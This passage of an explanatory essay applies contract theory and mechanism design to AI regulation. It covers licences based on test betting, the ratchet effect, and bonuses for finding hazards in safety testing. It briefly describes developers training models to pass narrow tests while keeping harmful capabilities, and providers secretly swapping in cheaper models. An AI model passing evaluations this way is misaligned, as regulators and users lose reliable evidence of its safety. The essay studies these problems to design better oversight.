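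Many sensible requirements do not meet the condition. Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to fail on less than 5% of prompts in English and in Spanish, measured separately. Model A fails on 9% of English prompts and no Spanish ones, while model B does the reverse. Both are non-compliant, but a service that sends each prompt to A or B at random fails on 4.5% in each language and so complies. Any menu that deters both A and B will also deter this service. It will also deter any single model that fails on 4.5% in each language, because its test results look the same as the service's.

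Singh and colleagues treat blending as a way around the rules, since it improves neither model. This is debatable in the chatbot example, because users of the blended service would see a failure rate of only 4.5% in either language. But the regulator has a problem even if it wants to admit the blend, because it can't do so while keeping out both A and B.

The same difficulty arises with most checklists in which failing any one item makes a developer non-compliant. Singh and colleagues offer two remedies, and both have drawbacks. The regulator can treat every blend of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the chatbot example, the two failure rates would then have to add up to less than 5%, so the regulator would exclude a model that fails on 3% of prompts in each language. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with an average, which always meets the condition. But if the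 limit on the average failure rate is 5%, model A passes despite failing on 9% of English prompts.

In the first experiment, the regulator banned three distributions over three possible outcomes, each giving two outcomes a 35% chance and the third a 30% chance. A developer could blend the three by switching equally among them, which produced each outcome a third of the time. When the regulator tested only for each banned distribution separately, this blend eventually looked different from all of them and earned a licence. The developer had no reason to apply if the regulator also tested for all blends.

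### Bird photographs and fairness gaps

Singh and colleagues also tried their licences on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by using the background instead of the bird. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

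The researchers trained one model the usual way, to minimise average error, and another to minimise error on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. The first relied on backgrounds and was non-compliant, while the second was compliant. The regulator's non-compliant set was the first model and all its blends with random guessing. A licence cost 15 and was worth at most 250. Its value grew when the test results were more likely for the developer's declared model than for the most similar non-compliant one.

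After 300 samples were used to find that most similar distribution, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the other model never earned back its fee of 15. The compliant model earned more on hard images, such as waterbirds on land, and about the same on easy ones.

This is a favourable test of the method, because the regulator already had a copy of the non-compliant model and built the non-compliant set from it. A model that relied on a different shortcut might fall outside that set, in which case the licence would give no guarantee against it.

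In the fairness experiment, the regulator doesn't need an example of a non-compliant model. It requires the positive prediction rates for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. This limit is loose, since a model that approves 10% of one group and 69% of the other would comply. The regulator repeatedly draws one person from each group and checks whether their predictions differ. Before each draw, the developer chooses a bet λ. Its stake is multiplied by 1 + 0.6λ if the predictions match and by 1 − 0.4λ if they differ. The developer therefore gains on average only if predictions differ in less than 60% of pairs.

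In simulations, developers with a gap of 60 points couldn't profit, and those with gaps of up to about 45 points joined. Some compliant developers with a gap of 50 points stayed out because predictions for two people can differ by chance even if the model treats both groups alike. If the model approves 10% of each group, for example, predictions still differ in 18% of pairs. In the simulated data, a gap of 50 points makes predictions differ in 58% of pairs, so the bet is barely profitable. At a gap of 55 points, they differ in 62% of pairs, so a compliant developer loses money however long the test runs. Singh and colleagues accept this error because it never lets a non-compliant developer profit.

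The licences' guarantees also assume that developers are rational and care about average profit. A developer that likes risk might pay the fee despite a poor chance of success, and a cautious one with a good model might not pay it. Limited liability causes less trouble here than it does with fines, because the regulator collects the fee in advance and the developer can't lose more than that. But a startup that can't afford the fee will stay out even if its model is safe.

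### Developers that shape what is measured

These guarantees depend on test results reflecting how a model will behave after release. Suppose a non-compliant model fails in 10% of real tasks, but its developer has trained it on cases similar to the test until it fails in only 2% of test episodes. In the 50-episode example, the developer's expected licence rises from 8.4 to 199. More episodes would make the problem worse, because the regulator would become more confident in the wrong answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers can satisfy narrow tests while their models keep harmful capabilities.

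A developer can also pass a test with one model and then serve another. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that may secretly send a client's requests to a cheaper model. Paying for each success can fail to prevent this. On 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much per task. If the client leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment either way, and earning it with Opus costs nearly three times as much on average.

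The contract that Velasevic and colleagues propose pays the provider a fixed sum when the client leaves, provided that the results so far are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. The sum is large enough that the provider prefers the promised model whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave. The researchers designed one such contract to make a provider choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that it also deterred the provider from choosing any other Claude model on the leaderboard they used. But they show that a contract which deters a provider from using one cheap model may not deter it from using another that is less accurate and more expensive than the first. A regulator could use the same idea to keep testing a model after licensing it, although the provider might still recognise the test cases.

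Firms can also learn from clear rules exactly how little they need to do. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates this with 80 firms over 240 periods, repeating each scenario 30 times. The firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rules require to openly breaking them. They learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and copy successful rivals. The simulation tracks a firm's real conduct separately from the signal the regulator measures, and counts how many firms are just inside the legal limit on each.

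Replacing vague rules with clear, machine-readable ones raised the share of firms whose conduct was just inside the limit from 36.7% to 41.1%. The share that appeared just inside the limit on the measured signal rose from 28.1% to 40.3%. A regulator that watched only the signal would therefore have thought that behaviour had changed almost three times as much as it had. Harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the simulation's scale. Updating the rules in response to harm reduced harm to 0.194, but had no clear effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit.

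The design worked better than the clear fixed rules when the regulator partly randomised its audits and reviewed firms after signs of actual harm, even if those signs were delayed and unreliable. With the same expected number of audits, the share of firms just inside the limit fell to 38.0% and harm to 0.177. In a smaller set of runs, removing the harm-based reviews raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomisation raised it only to 0.179. The full design didn't stop firms from exploiting loopholes, and one such strategy became slightly more common. Harm was also no lower than under the original vague rules.

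These results show that gaming can arise under certain assumptions, not how often it happens. The model uses assumed costs and harms for each strategy instead of estimates from real firms, and it assumes that strategies close to the limit are cheaper and more harmful. It leaves out courts, lobbying and legal challenges, and it doesn't represent AI developers in particular. The finding that the anti-gaming design moved firms away from the limit also doesn't hold if "close to the limit" is defined more broadly.

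Licences based on e-values could reduce one cause of this crowding. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a developer that is sure to pass gains nothing by improving further. In the 50-episode example, a developer with a 9% failure rate can expect at most about 1.7 times its fee, however it bets, while one with a 2% failure rate can expect about 20 times. A developer would have good reason to get its failure rate well below the 10% limit, but it would gain just as much if it improved only its test results.

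## Regulating the same developer repeatedly

A regulator can also learn about a developer from how it behaved under earlier rules. If a developer took on a large safety job last year for modest pay, its costs are probably low, and the regulator may want to pay it less this year. Whether the regulator gains from knowing this depends mainly on commitment, meaning its ability to bind itself in advance to terms it will later want to change.

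### A regulator that can keep its promises

Suppose the regulator uses the earlier safety-effort menu for two years, and the developer's unit cost is the same in both years, either 2 or 4 with equal odds. Each year, a low-cost developer provides 8 units of effort for a payment of 24 and makes a profit of 8, while a high-cost developer provides 4 units for 16 and breaks even. The regulator nets an average of 20 a year, or 40 in total, since neither side discounts the future.

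The developer's choice in the first year reveals its cost, so the regulator will want to change both offers in the second. It could switch to the offers it would have made if it had known the cost from the start, paying 16 for 8 units if the cost is low or 24 for 6 if it is high. It would then net 25 on average in the second year.

A developer that expects these changes will behave differently in the first year. If a low-cost developer takes the larger job, it earns 8 in the first year and nothing in the second. If it takes the smaller job, it still earns 8 in the first year, and it earns another 12 in the second, when the regulator pays it 24 for 6 units that cost it 12 in total. Both types therefore take the smaller job, and the regulator nets 16 in the first year and 18 in the second, for a total of 34 instead of 40.

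The regulator does better if it can commit to repeating the one-year menu and ignoring what it has learned. *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) studies a regulator that can commit for the whole relationship. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) cites it for the result that such a regulator should offer the same scheme twice if the firm's type never changes.

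The proof for this example starts with any two-year scheme and replaces each type's effort and payment in the two years with their averages. The developer's total cost and total pay stay the same, so it makes the same choice. The regulator does at least as well, because each extra unit of effort in a year is worth less than the last. For instance, 10 units one year and 2 the next are worth 68 to the public, while 6 units in both years are worth 84. The averaged scheme is a one-year menu used twice, and no one-year menu yields more than 20.

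### Developers whose costs change

A developer's costs may change from year to year, for example because its old safeguards don't work on a new kind of model. Baron and Besanko allow for such changes and assume that only the firm sees them. In their model, the best policy depends on how much the firm's information in one period reveals about later periods. Laffont and Tirole note that if costs in different years are unrelated, all the inefficiency falls in the first year. When the developer signs the contract, it knows no more about its later costs than the regulator does, so it can't demand a rent for them.

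Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, extend this analysis to any number of periods. They define the impulse response as how strongly a small change in the agent's initial type affects each later type. The principal should distort the agent's later choices only where this response isn't zero, because only those distortions reduce the rent the agent can demand at the start.

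Suppose that each year the developer's cost has a 75% chance of staying the same and a 25% chance of switching between 2 and 4. A developer with low costs now is 50 percentage points more likely than a high-cost one to have low costs next year, 25 points more likely the year after, and so on. If a developer has reported high costs every year up to year *n*, a regulator with full commitment should ask it for

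$$q_n = 6 - 2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{n-1}$$

units of effort. This is 4 units in the first year, 4.7 in the second, 5.1 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth, approaching the efficient 6. Once a developer has reported low costs, the regulator asks it for the efficient effort from then on, even if its costs later rise.

Asking for less effort in later years still discourages a low-cost developer from lying in the first year, but the effect is weaker because its own costs may be high by then. The regulator nets 22.3 on average in the second year, compared with 20 if costs never change and 25 if each year's costs are unrelated to the last.

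To get this result, however, the regulator must pay a high-cost developer less than its costs in the first year, in exchange for a chance of profit later. In a two-year version, the developer would receive 13.7 for work that costs it 16. It would need money to cover the loss and confidence that the regulator would honour the later terms.

The pattern also depends on how costs change. Pavan and colleagues compare two earlier models. In David Besanko's, each period's type is a fraction of the previous one plus a random shock, and the distortion never quite disappears. Marco Battaglini's has two types, as in the example above, and the distortion ends as soon as the agent becomes the better type. Pavan and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' impulse responses.

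They also point out that lying is harder when information arrives over time. A developer must report this year's cost before it knows next year's, so it can't plan its false reports around the whole sequence of costs. But their results assume that the principal can commit.

### The ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers had reason to distrust such commitments, because a planner who saw a factory beat its target could raise the target the next year. Managers therefore held back output. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modelled this with a planner who can't commit to how the incentive scheme will change.

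Laffont and Tirole give two reasons why a regulator may be unable to commit. One administration can't bind the next, and the parties may be unable to describe future tasks or technologies. Either could apply to AI. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* argues that incomplete commitment is the realistic assumption for utilities too, and gives the United Kingdom as an example.

In the safety-effort example, a regulator without commitment can try to pay the developer to reveal its cost in the first year. A low-cost developer that does so will earn nothing in the second year. If it imitated a high-cost developer instead, it would earn 8 in the first year and 12 in the second. The regulator must therefore let it earn 20 in the first year, which means paying 36 for 8 units of effort that cost the developer 16 in total.

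But a high-cost developer will now want the larger job as well. It can take the 36, spend 32 on the work and keep 4. In the second year, the regulator will offer it only 16 for another 8 units, so it will quit. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run".

If the developer values a dollar of next year's profit at δ dollars today, the regulator must pay 24 + 12δ for the larger job. This exceeds the high-cost developer's expense of 32 whenever δ is greater than 2/3, so a menu with jobs of 8 and 4 units can't separate the types. A shorter second period has the same effect as a lower δ. Suppose the regulator guaranteed its terms for the first ten months of a fifteen-month licence. The remaining five months would matter half as much as the first ten, so the menu would separate the types, but the regulator would have to be able to keep that commitment for ten months.

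When δ is 1, the regulator can still separate the types by making the two jobs more different. Adding the two types' incentive conditions shows that the larger job must exceed the smaller one by at least 6 units. The best such menu pays 36 for 9 units or 12 for 3 units. A high-cost developer gains nothing by taking the larger job, because it would spend the whole 36 on the work. A low-cost developer earns 18 whether it reveals its cost or imitates a high-cost developer. The regulator nets 13.5 on average in the first year, because one type does too much work and the other too little. It nets 25 on average in the second year.

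The regulator could instead avoid learning anything in the first year by offering everyone 24 for 6 units. Both types accept, so neither reveals its cost. This is called pooling. The regulator nets 18 in the first year and then uses the ordinary menu in the second, for a total of 38. A low-cost developer does 6 units instead of the efficient 8, just as a factory manager would hold back output.

Separation does slightly better here, with a total of 38.5. But pooling would do better if the second period were at least 12% longer than the first. A longer future makes hiding more valuable, so the regulator would have to make the first-year jobs even more different to prevent it.

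Some low-cost developers may reveal their costs while others hide them. Suppose the regulator offers 36 for 9 units or 16 for 4. If it expected every low-cost developer to take the larger job, a low-cost developer that took the smaller job would earn 8 in the first year and 12 in the second, more than the 18 it would earn by revealing its cost. If the regulator expected none to take the larger job, that developer would earn only 8 in each year, because the regulator would still suspect it of having low costs. In equilibrium, half of low-cost developers take the larger job. The regulator then estimates a one-in-three chance that a developer taking the smaller job has low costs, and offers a second-year menu whose smaller job is 5 units. A low-cost developer that hides its cost earns 8 and then 10, the same total of 18 as one that reveals it.

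A regulator with some power to commit can do better. *Commitment and Fairness in a Dynamic Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987) proposes that the firm agree to stay as long as the regulator's later terms would let a firm of the type it claimed to be break even. In the example, a high-cost developer that took the payment of 36 would have to do another 8 units the next year for 16, losing 16. It would therefore choose the smaller job, and the ordinary jobs of 8 and 4 units would separate the types again.

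The regulator could also sign a two-year contract that neither side can change without the other's consent. This would let it spread a low-cost developer's promised profit over both years, paying 24 for 8 units in the first and 28 in the second. A high-cost developer would lose money by accepting those terms. However, after learning that a developer has high costs, the regulator would still propose raising its effort from 4 units to 6, and the developer would have no reason to refuse. A low-cost developer would therefore gain more by pretending to have high costs, so the regulator must promise it a total profit of 20 instead of 16.

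| Arrangement | First-year effort (low-cost, high-cost) | First-year payment (low-cost, high-cost) | Low-cost developer's profit over two years | Regulator's average payoff over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 8, 4 | 24, 16 | 16 | 40 |
| Two-year contract, changed only by consent | 8, 4 | 24, 16 | 20 | 39 |
| Developer agrees not to quit | 8, 4 | 36, 16 | 20 | 39 |
| No commitment, very different jobs | 9, 3 | 36, 12 | 18 | 38.5 |
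| No commitment, one job for everyone | 6, 6 | 24, 24 | 20 | 38 |
| No commitment, half of low-cost developers reveal | 9 or 4, 4 | 36 or 16, 16 | 18 | 37.6 |

The low-cost developer earns more in every case where the regulator can't fully commit. It knows in advance that the regulator may break its promises, so it either hides its cost or demands more money to reveal it.

Partial revelation does worst in this example, but Freixas and colleagues find that it can be the planner's best choice under other assumptions. Their planner pays a bonus for each unit of output above a quota, so a productive firm that hides its productivity gives up some of its bonus. The firm weighs this loss against the later profit from being underestimated. In the paper's example, where the cost of production rises with the square of output, doubling the bonus quadruples the cost of hiding. When hiding costs more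 at higher bonuses, the planner's best first-period bonus is at least as large as it would be in a one-period relationship, because a larger bonus also encourages the firm to reveal its productivity.

### More than two types

With more than two possible costs, separating developers quickly becomes impractical. Consider two neighbouring types with unit costs c and c′, where c′ is slightly higher. Pretending to have cost c′ lets the developer with cost c save c′ − c on each unit that the regulator buys in the second year. The regulator must pay it at least this much extra in the first year to reveal itself, but the payment must not tempt the other developer to take the money and quit. Writing q and q′ for their first-year efforts, and with no discounting, the two conditions together require

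$$(c' - c)(q - q') \ge (c' - c)(10 - c')$$

Here 10 − c′ is the efficient effort for a developer with cost c′, and the regulator would ask for that effort in the second year. The cost difference cancels, so the two jobs must differ by at least 10 − c′ units, however close the developers' costs are. For example, if the costs are 2 and 2.01, the developer with the lower cost must do at least 7.99 units more.

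These differences add up. If there are eleven possible costs, evenly spaced from 2 to 4, the regulator can separate them all only by asking the lowest-cost developer for at least 69 more units of effort than the highest-cost one. But effort beyond 10 units has no value to the public in this example, so no sensible regulator would do this.

Laffont and Tirole prove a stronger result for a continuous range of types. When the regulator sees only the firm's final cost, no first-period scheme can make every type reveal itself. If one did, a firm could copy a slightly less efficient type. It would lose almost nothing in the first period, because it was already choosing its best option and the change is small. In the second period, the regulator would slightly underestimate its efficiency, and the firm would earn a profit of about that amount. If the two types are close enough, this profit is larger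 than the first-period loss.

The regulator can't solve this by paying more for low costs, because a less efficient firm would then copy a more efficient one, collect the higher payment and quit. Some types must therefore pool, meaning they choose the same cost. When the range of types is narrow, Laffont and Tirole find that the regulator must accept a lot of pooling, even though it would separate the types completely in a one-period relationship. They conclude that without commitment, regulators can give firms only weak incentives.

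Pooling changes which firms work hard. If the regulator sets a single cost target, inefficient firms must work very hard to reach it, while efficient ones can relax. In a version of the model with evenly spread types and a simple effort cost, the average marginal cost of effort in the first period is the same as under full commitment.

### Safeguards that become the minimum standard

An AI developer could face a similar problem if it finds an inexpensive way to make its models safer, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons and rarely blocks legitimate research. If the developer tells the regulator how little the filter costs, the regulator may require the filter next year and then ask for more. A developer that expects this may keep the cost to itself or delay using the filter.

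A regulator of AI may have no power to pay for safety work, so a developer that hides its low cost could gain a weaker requirement instead of a larger payment. In the earlier example without payments, where each developer earned 20 from its model, a minimum of 5 units left a low-cost developer a profit of 10 a year. If that developer revealed its cost by voluntarily doing 8 units, the regulator could raise the minimum to 10 units, which would eliminate its profit.

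The result could be different if the regulator applied the new minimum to everyone. With a minimum of 10 units, high-cost developers would leave the market, and the low-cost developer might gain their customers. If the low-cost developer's earnings rose from 20 to more than 30, it would make more profit than before, despite spending 20 on safety. It would then have a good reason to show the regulator that its safety costs are low.

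Customers may also reward a developer for being good at safety. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model, in which an agent may try to appear inefficient, with one by Bengt Holmström, in which agents try to appear efficient because a competitive market pays them according to their past performance. A developer that sells to hospitals or banks may have both incentives, since the regulator will also learn from the safety record that attracts customers.

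Laffont and Tirole cite brief examples from other industries as evidence of ratcheting. Electric utilities often lose the benefit of cutting their costs when the regulator next revises their prices. Oil companies charged successful petrol station operators much higher rents. Workers at a Levi's factory hid finished clothes to avoid looking too productive. Pieceworkers commonly feared that management would cut the rate if they worked faster, and workplace studies going back to the 1930s also describe workers deliberately limiting their output.

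These examples make the basic incentive plausible, but they don't show how much it would matter for AI. A factory can cut one worker's piece rate, whereas a law on AI usually sets the same rules for many developers. The model fits best where a regulator negotiates with each developer separately, for example over the conditions for releasing a particular AI system. Each concession can then become the starting point for the next negotiation.

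A regulator could reduce developers' incentive to hide their costs by fixing its requirements for a set period, or by basing them on what the safest practice costs a typical developer rather than on each developer's own costs. But fixed requirements can become outdated, and a standard based on typical costs leaves more profit to developers with unusually low costs. *Fragile Commitments* (1992) treats utility regulation as a game among investors, consumers and the regulator, and consumers may press a regulator to break a promise that leaves a company with high profits.

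### Learning without a prior

In all these models, the regulator starts with correct probabilities for each type. A regulator of a new technology might not know the possible costs, let alone how common each is.

Computer scientists have designed algorithms that learn such facts by trying offers and observing the responses. They judge an algorithm by its regret, the total amount by which its results fall short of the best possible. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round approaches zero. Regret of 10√T, for example, averages 1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000.

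*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal that uses payments to influence an agent while both are learning. The agent's actions affect its own reward, the principal's reward and the situation both will face next. For example, a developer's decision to release a model today may determine what risks it has to manage tomorrow. The principal wants to maximise the two parties' combined reward, in which payments cancel out.

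In the first phase, the principal estimates the smallest payment that will make the agent choose each action a in each situation s:

$$\tau^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects without payments if it takes action a and then acts in its own interest. The required payment is the difference between this and the agent's best alternative, and the principal finds it by binary search. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 2.2 and the regulator knows only that the cost is between 0 and 8. The regulator first offers 4, and the developer accepts. The developer then refuses 2 and accepts 3, 2.5 and 2.25. After these five offers, the regulator knows the cost is between 2 and 2.25.

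In the second phase, the principal uses these payments to steer the agent and a standard learning algorithm to find which actions are worth paying for. Helou proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the combined reward per round approaches the best possible level.

The proof assumes that the agent visits every situation often enough for the principal to learn about it, and that the agent's own regret grows more slowly than T whatever payments the principal offers. The second assumption means the agent can't keep refusing offers that would benefit it. The principal keeps each offer in place long enough that an agent refusing a profitable one throughout would exceed the regret allowed.

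A developer that thinks ahead might behave differently. In the example, it could refuse the first offer of 4, giving up a profit of 1.8. The regulator would wrongly conclude that the test costs more than 4 and search between 4 and 8. The developer would then earn at least 1.8 each time it accepted a later offer, so it would soon recover the profit it gave up. This is the ratchet effect again, and Helou's assumption about the agent's regret rules it out.

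Helou's simulation tests only part of the scheme. An agent heading for a goal can take a fast route that pollutes, a slower one that pollutes less, or a costly detour that reduces the pollution. Without payments, it learns to take the fast route most of the time. A fixed subsidy for the detour reduces pollution and raises the combined reward, but the principal doesn't have to discover the right subsidy.

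*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) models an agent that thinks ahead. In each round, the agent draws a private type at random, reports a type to the principal and takes an action that the principal can't see. It may lie now to get better terms later. The principal doesn't know how likely each type is, how either side's rewards depend on types and actions, or how much the agent values the future. It observes only the agent's reports and its own rewards.

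To discourage strategic lying, the principal delays its response to what it learns. Suppose a developer can give up 1 this month to make the regulator overestimate its costs, which will then raise its profit by 2 a month for as long as they deal with each other. If the developer values each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's, and the regulator waits D months before changing its terms, the lie is worth

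$$2 \times \frac{0.9^D}{1 - 0.9} = 20 \times 0.9^D$$

to the developer. With a delay of 29 months, this falls below 1, so lying no longer pays. But a more patient developer would require a much longer delay. If it valued each month at 99% of the previous one, the regulator would have to wait 528 months, or 44 years.

Once the delay has made the agent act almost as if only the present mattered, the principal can estimate the agent's preferences from its reports. It uses tests similar to a binary search, then matches the results to the different types. The number of rounds needed grows only slowly with the precision required. The principal then tries the terms that look most promising, with a safety margin in case it has misjudged what the agent will accept. Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly in proportion to √T.

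Both algorithms work without knowledge of the probabilities, but they require the regulator to commit to a procedure. Wu and colleagues' delay would deter lying only if the developer believed that the regulator would wait before using what it had learned. Helou's second phase pays the agent as little as possible for each action, and in the two-year example this treatment leads a low-cost developer to hide its low costs.

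The guarantees also apply to large numbers of rounds. If the regulator and developer negotiate terms for each major model, they may have only a few rounds a year, and their relationship could end before the average loss becomes small. Counting each test or small deployment as a round would give them far more rounds, but it would also give the developer more chances to benefit from an early lie. The agent in *Learning to Lead* also draws a new type each round, so it has no permanent cost to conceal, unlike the developer in the two-year example.

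## Paying a developer to test a model it does not yet understand

When a developer doesn't yet know whether its new AI model is dangerous, as with Fryer's startups, the regulator has to get the developer to test it. The regulator can't observe the testing, and the developer will usually find no danger whether it tests well, badly or not at all.

Economists have studied this problem mainly for venture capital and research contracts. In Bergemann and Hege's *The Financing of Innovation* (2001), an investor funds an entrepreneur whose project may be good or bad, and neither knows which. Each round of work has some chance of success if the project is good and none if it is bad, so every failed round makes both sides more pessimistic.

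Neither the paper nor the other contract models in this section are about AI, but they can be applied to safety testing if "success" means finding a hazard. An AI model with a hidden flaw then takes the place of the good project, and the regulator, like the investor, pays for a search without knowing whether there is anything to find.

### The price of another test

Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of containing a hazard, such as a way around its safeguards that would help criminals attack a power grid. (The numbers are invented, with money in millions of dollars.) A genuine test costs the developer 1. If there is a hazard, the test finds it with probability 0.4, and it never raises a false alarm. Finding the hazard lets the developer fix it before release, which is worth 25 to the public. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a hazard at

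$$\beta_n = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6^n}{0.3 \times 0.6^n + 0.7}$$

The regulator can pay the developer a bonus for demonstrating a hazard. If it paid for each test instead, the developer could collect the money for a token test. A developer with one remaining chance to test will use it if the bonus, multiplied by the probability of finding a hazard, covers the test's cost of 1.

| Clean tests so far | Probability of a hazard | Smallest bonus that makes one more test worthwhile |
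|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.205 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 29.5 |

The bonus has to rise because each test that finds nothing makes the next one less likely to find anything, while the cost of a test stays the same. A find is worth 25 to the public, so only the first three tests are worth their cost.

In the research contracts, the agent cares about success only because of the payment. But an AI developer that finds a hazard in its own model also loses money on the repair and the delay. If those losses come to 5, every bonus in the table must be 5 higher, or the developer will prefer not to test.

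### The profit from a skipped test

A schedule that pays 8.3 for a hazard found in the first month, 12.2 in the second and 18.7 in the third rewards a developer for doing nothing at first.

Consider only the first two months. A developer that tests in both breaks even on average. If it secretly skips the first test and reports that it found nothing, the regulator lowers its estimate of the risk to 0.205 and offers 12.2 for a find in the second month. The developer knows that nobody has tested the model, so it still puts the risk at 0.30. It therefore expects the second test to bring in

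$$0.30 \times 0.4 \times 12.2 - 1 \approx 0.47$$

If a developer and a regulator agree about the risk when they sign the contract, but the developer then secretly skips the test, they will disagree a month later because only the developer knows the test wasn't run. Bergemann and Hege describe this as a hidden action in one period becoming private information in the next. In their analysis, an entrepreneur earns a rent from this information because it controls the work that everyone else would learn from.

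To get the developer to run the first test, the regulator must make testing at least as profitable as waiting, so it must pay 12.2 in the first month too. The developer then earns 0.47 on average for testing honestly.

Waiting is even more attractive over three months. Under the rising schedule, the developer earns its highest expected profit, 1.24, by skipping the first two tests and running only the last. This lowers the chance of finding a hazard from 23.5% to 12%. A developer that found a hazard in the first month would also gain by hiding it until the third. With a flat bonus of 18.7, the developer gains nothing by skipping tests or hiding a hazard.

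Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, derive the general rule. If T is the last period in which the agent should work, c is the cost of a test, λ is the chance that it finds a hazard that is there, and β is the probability of a hazard just before the test, then the bonuses are

$$b_T = \frac{c}{\beta_T \lambda}, \qquad b_t = (1-\delta)\,\frac{c}{\beta_t \lambda} + \delta\, b_{t+1}$$

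As before, δ is the value today of a dollar next period. The bonus is the same in every period when δ is 1, but when δ is 0.9, the three bonuses in the example are 17.1, 18.1 and 18.7. They rise slowly enough that an impatient developer gains nothing by waiting.

A longer contract therefore raises the price of every test in it:

| Tests in the contract | Flat bonus | Chance of finding a hazard | Public value minus testing costs | Developer's expected profit | Regulator's payoff |
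|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 12.0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 19.2% | 2.92 | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 23.5% | 3.19 | 1.71 | 1.48 |

The regulator does best to pay for only two tests, although three would be efficient. After the second, it would have to refuse a third test that was still worth doing. If the developer expected the regulator to give in and offer 18.7 for a find in the third month, it would skip the first two tests and wait for that offer. As with the ratchet effect, the outcome depends on whether the regulator can commit.

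If the developer has money, the regulator can avoid this loss by charging a fee in advance. It could charge 3.19 and pay the full public value of 25 for a find. The developer would then choose to run all three tests and break even on average. But 76% of the time it would find nothing after spending 6.19 on the fee and the tests, which a startup may be unable to afford. Halac and colleagues find that when the principal can't collect money from the agent, every agent who does any testing earns a rent and none tests more than is efficient.

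### Grants for testing

A regulator could help a developer that is short of money by paying for its tests in advance. Bergemann and Hege model a similar arrangement, in which an entrepreneur with no money of their own can spend the investor's money on themselves instead of on the project.

A regulator that gives the developer a grant of 1 for a test still has to offer the same bonus as if the developer were spending its own money, because the developer could keep the grant instead of running the test. The regulator therefore pays for the test twice, and the last test it funds must be worth at least 2 to the public instead of 1. In Bergemann and Hege's model, funding stops when the probability of success is twice the efficient cutoff. In the example, the cutoff would be 0.2 instead of 0.1, so the regulator would again fund two tests instead of three.

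Bergemann and Hege find that watching the developer can make things worse if the investor can't prove in court what it sees. Suppose the regulator knows that the developer kept last month's grant instead of running the test. Nobody has learned anything, so the risk is still 0.30 and a test is still worth funding. The developer can therefore make the same request every month. The investor in the model can discourage this only by releasing money more slowly, eventually at a very low rate.

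An investor that can't see the work becomes more pessimistic after every reported failure, even if the entrepreneur did no work. Funding then ends after a limited number of rounds, so the entrepreneur has less reason to waste them. Bergemann and Hege concluded in 2001 that this effect always outweighs the rent the entrepreneur earns because the work is hidden. The abstract of the published version, *The Financing of Innovation* (Hege and Bergemann, 2005), instead describes a trade-off between the two. Their earlier paper, *Venture capital financing, moral hazard, and learning* (1998), found that financing improves when investors monitor the project and occasionally replace its managers. For AI, observing the tests should help more if the regulator can also act on what it sees, for example by withholding a licence.

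### Developers that differ in testing skill

Halac and colleagues add a second kind of private information, the agent's ability. Suppose half of developers are skilled testers, whose tests find an existing hazard with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the rest. Each developer knows its own skill, but the regulator doesn't. A test costs 1 for both types.

A skilled developer is more likely to find an existing hazard, which favors testing longer, but it also learns more from finding nothing, which favors stopping sooner. After two clean tests by a skilled developer, the probability of a hazard is 6.4%, and a third test would be worth 0.96, just below its cost. The skilled developer should therefore stop after two tests, while an unskilled developer should run three.

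Neither hidden skill nor hidden effort would cost the regulator anything by itself, provided that developers can pay fees. If the regulator could see the tests, it could pay 1 for each and let developers choose a contract for two tests or three. Developers would make no profit, so they would gain nothing by lying about their skill. If the regulator knew each developer's skill, it could charge a skilled developer 4.48 in advance and an unskilled one 3.19, and pay either 25 for a find. These fees equal the expected public value of the testing minus its cost, so developers would again make no profit.

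These schemes fail when skill and effort are both hidden. The regulator can't pay for tests it can't see, and a skilled developer can claim to be unskilled, pay 3.19 instead of 4.48, and keep the other 1.29.

This result depends on skill being the developer's private information. If the cost of a test were private instead, the regulator would generally have to leave some developers a rent even if it saw every test, as in the one-shot menu for safety effort.

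Halac and colleagues prove that the best menu makes high-ability agents work for the efficient length of time and low-ability agents stop too early, or at best on time. In the example, it offers these contracts:

| Contract | Fee in advance | Bonus for a find | Tests | Developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For skilled developers | 3.69 | 25 | 2 | 0.79 |
| For unskilled developers | 0.47 | 12.2 | 2 | 0 |

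The unskilled developer stops after two tests, although a third would be worth 0.27 to the public after costs. To get the third test, the regulator would have to raise the bonus in the unskilled developer's contract to 18.7. That would make the contract more attractive to skilled developers and raise their rent by 0.39. Since the two types are equally common, the regulator loses less by giving up the third test.

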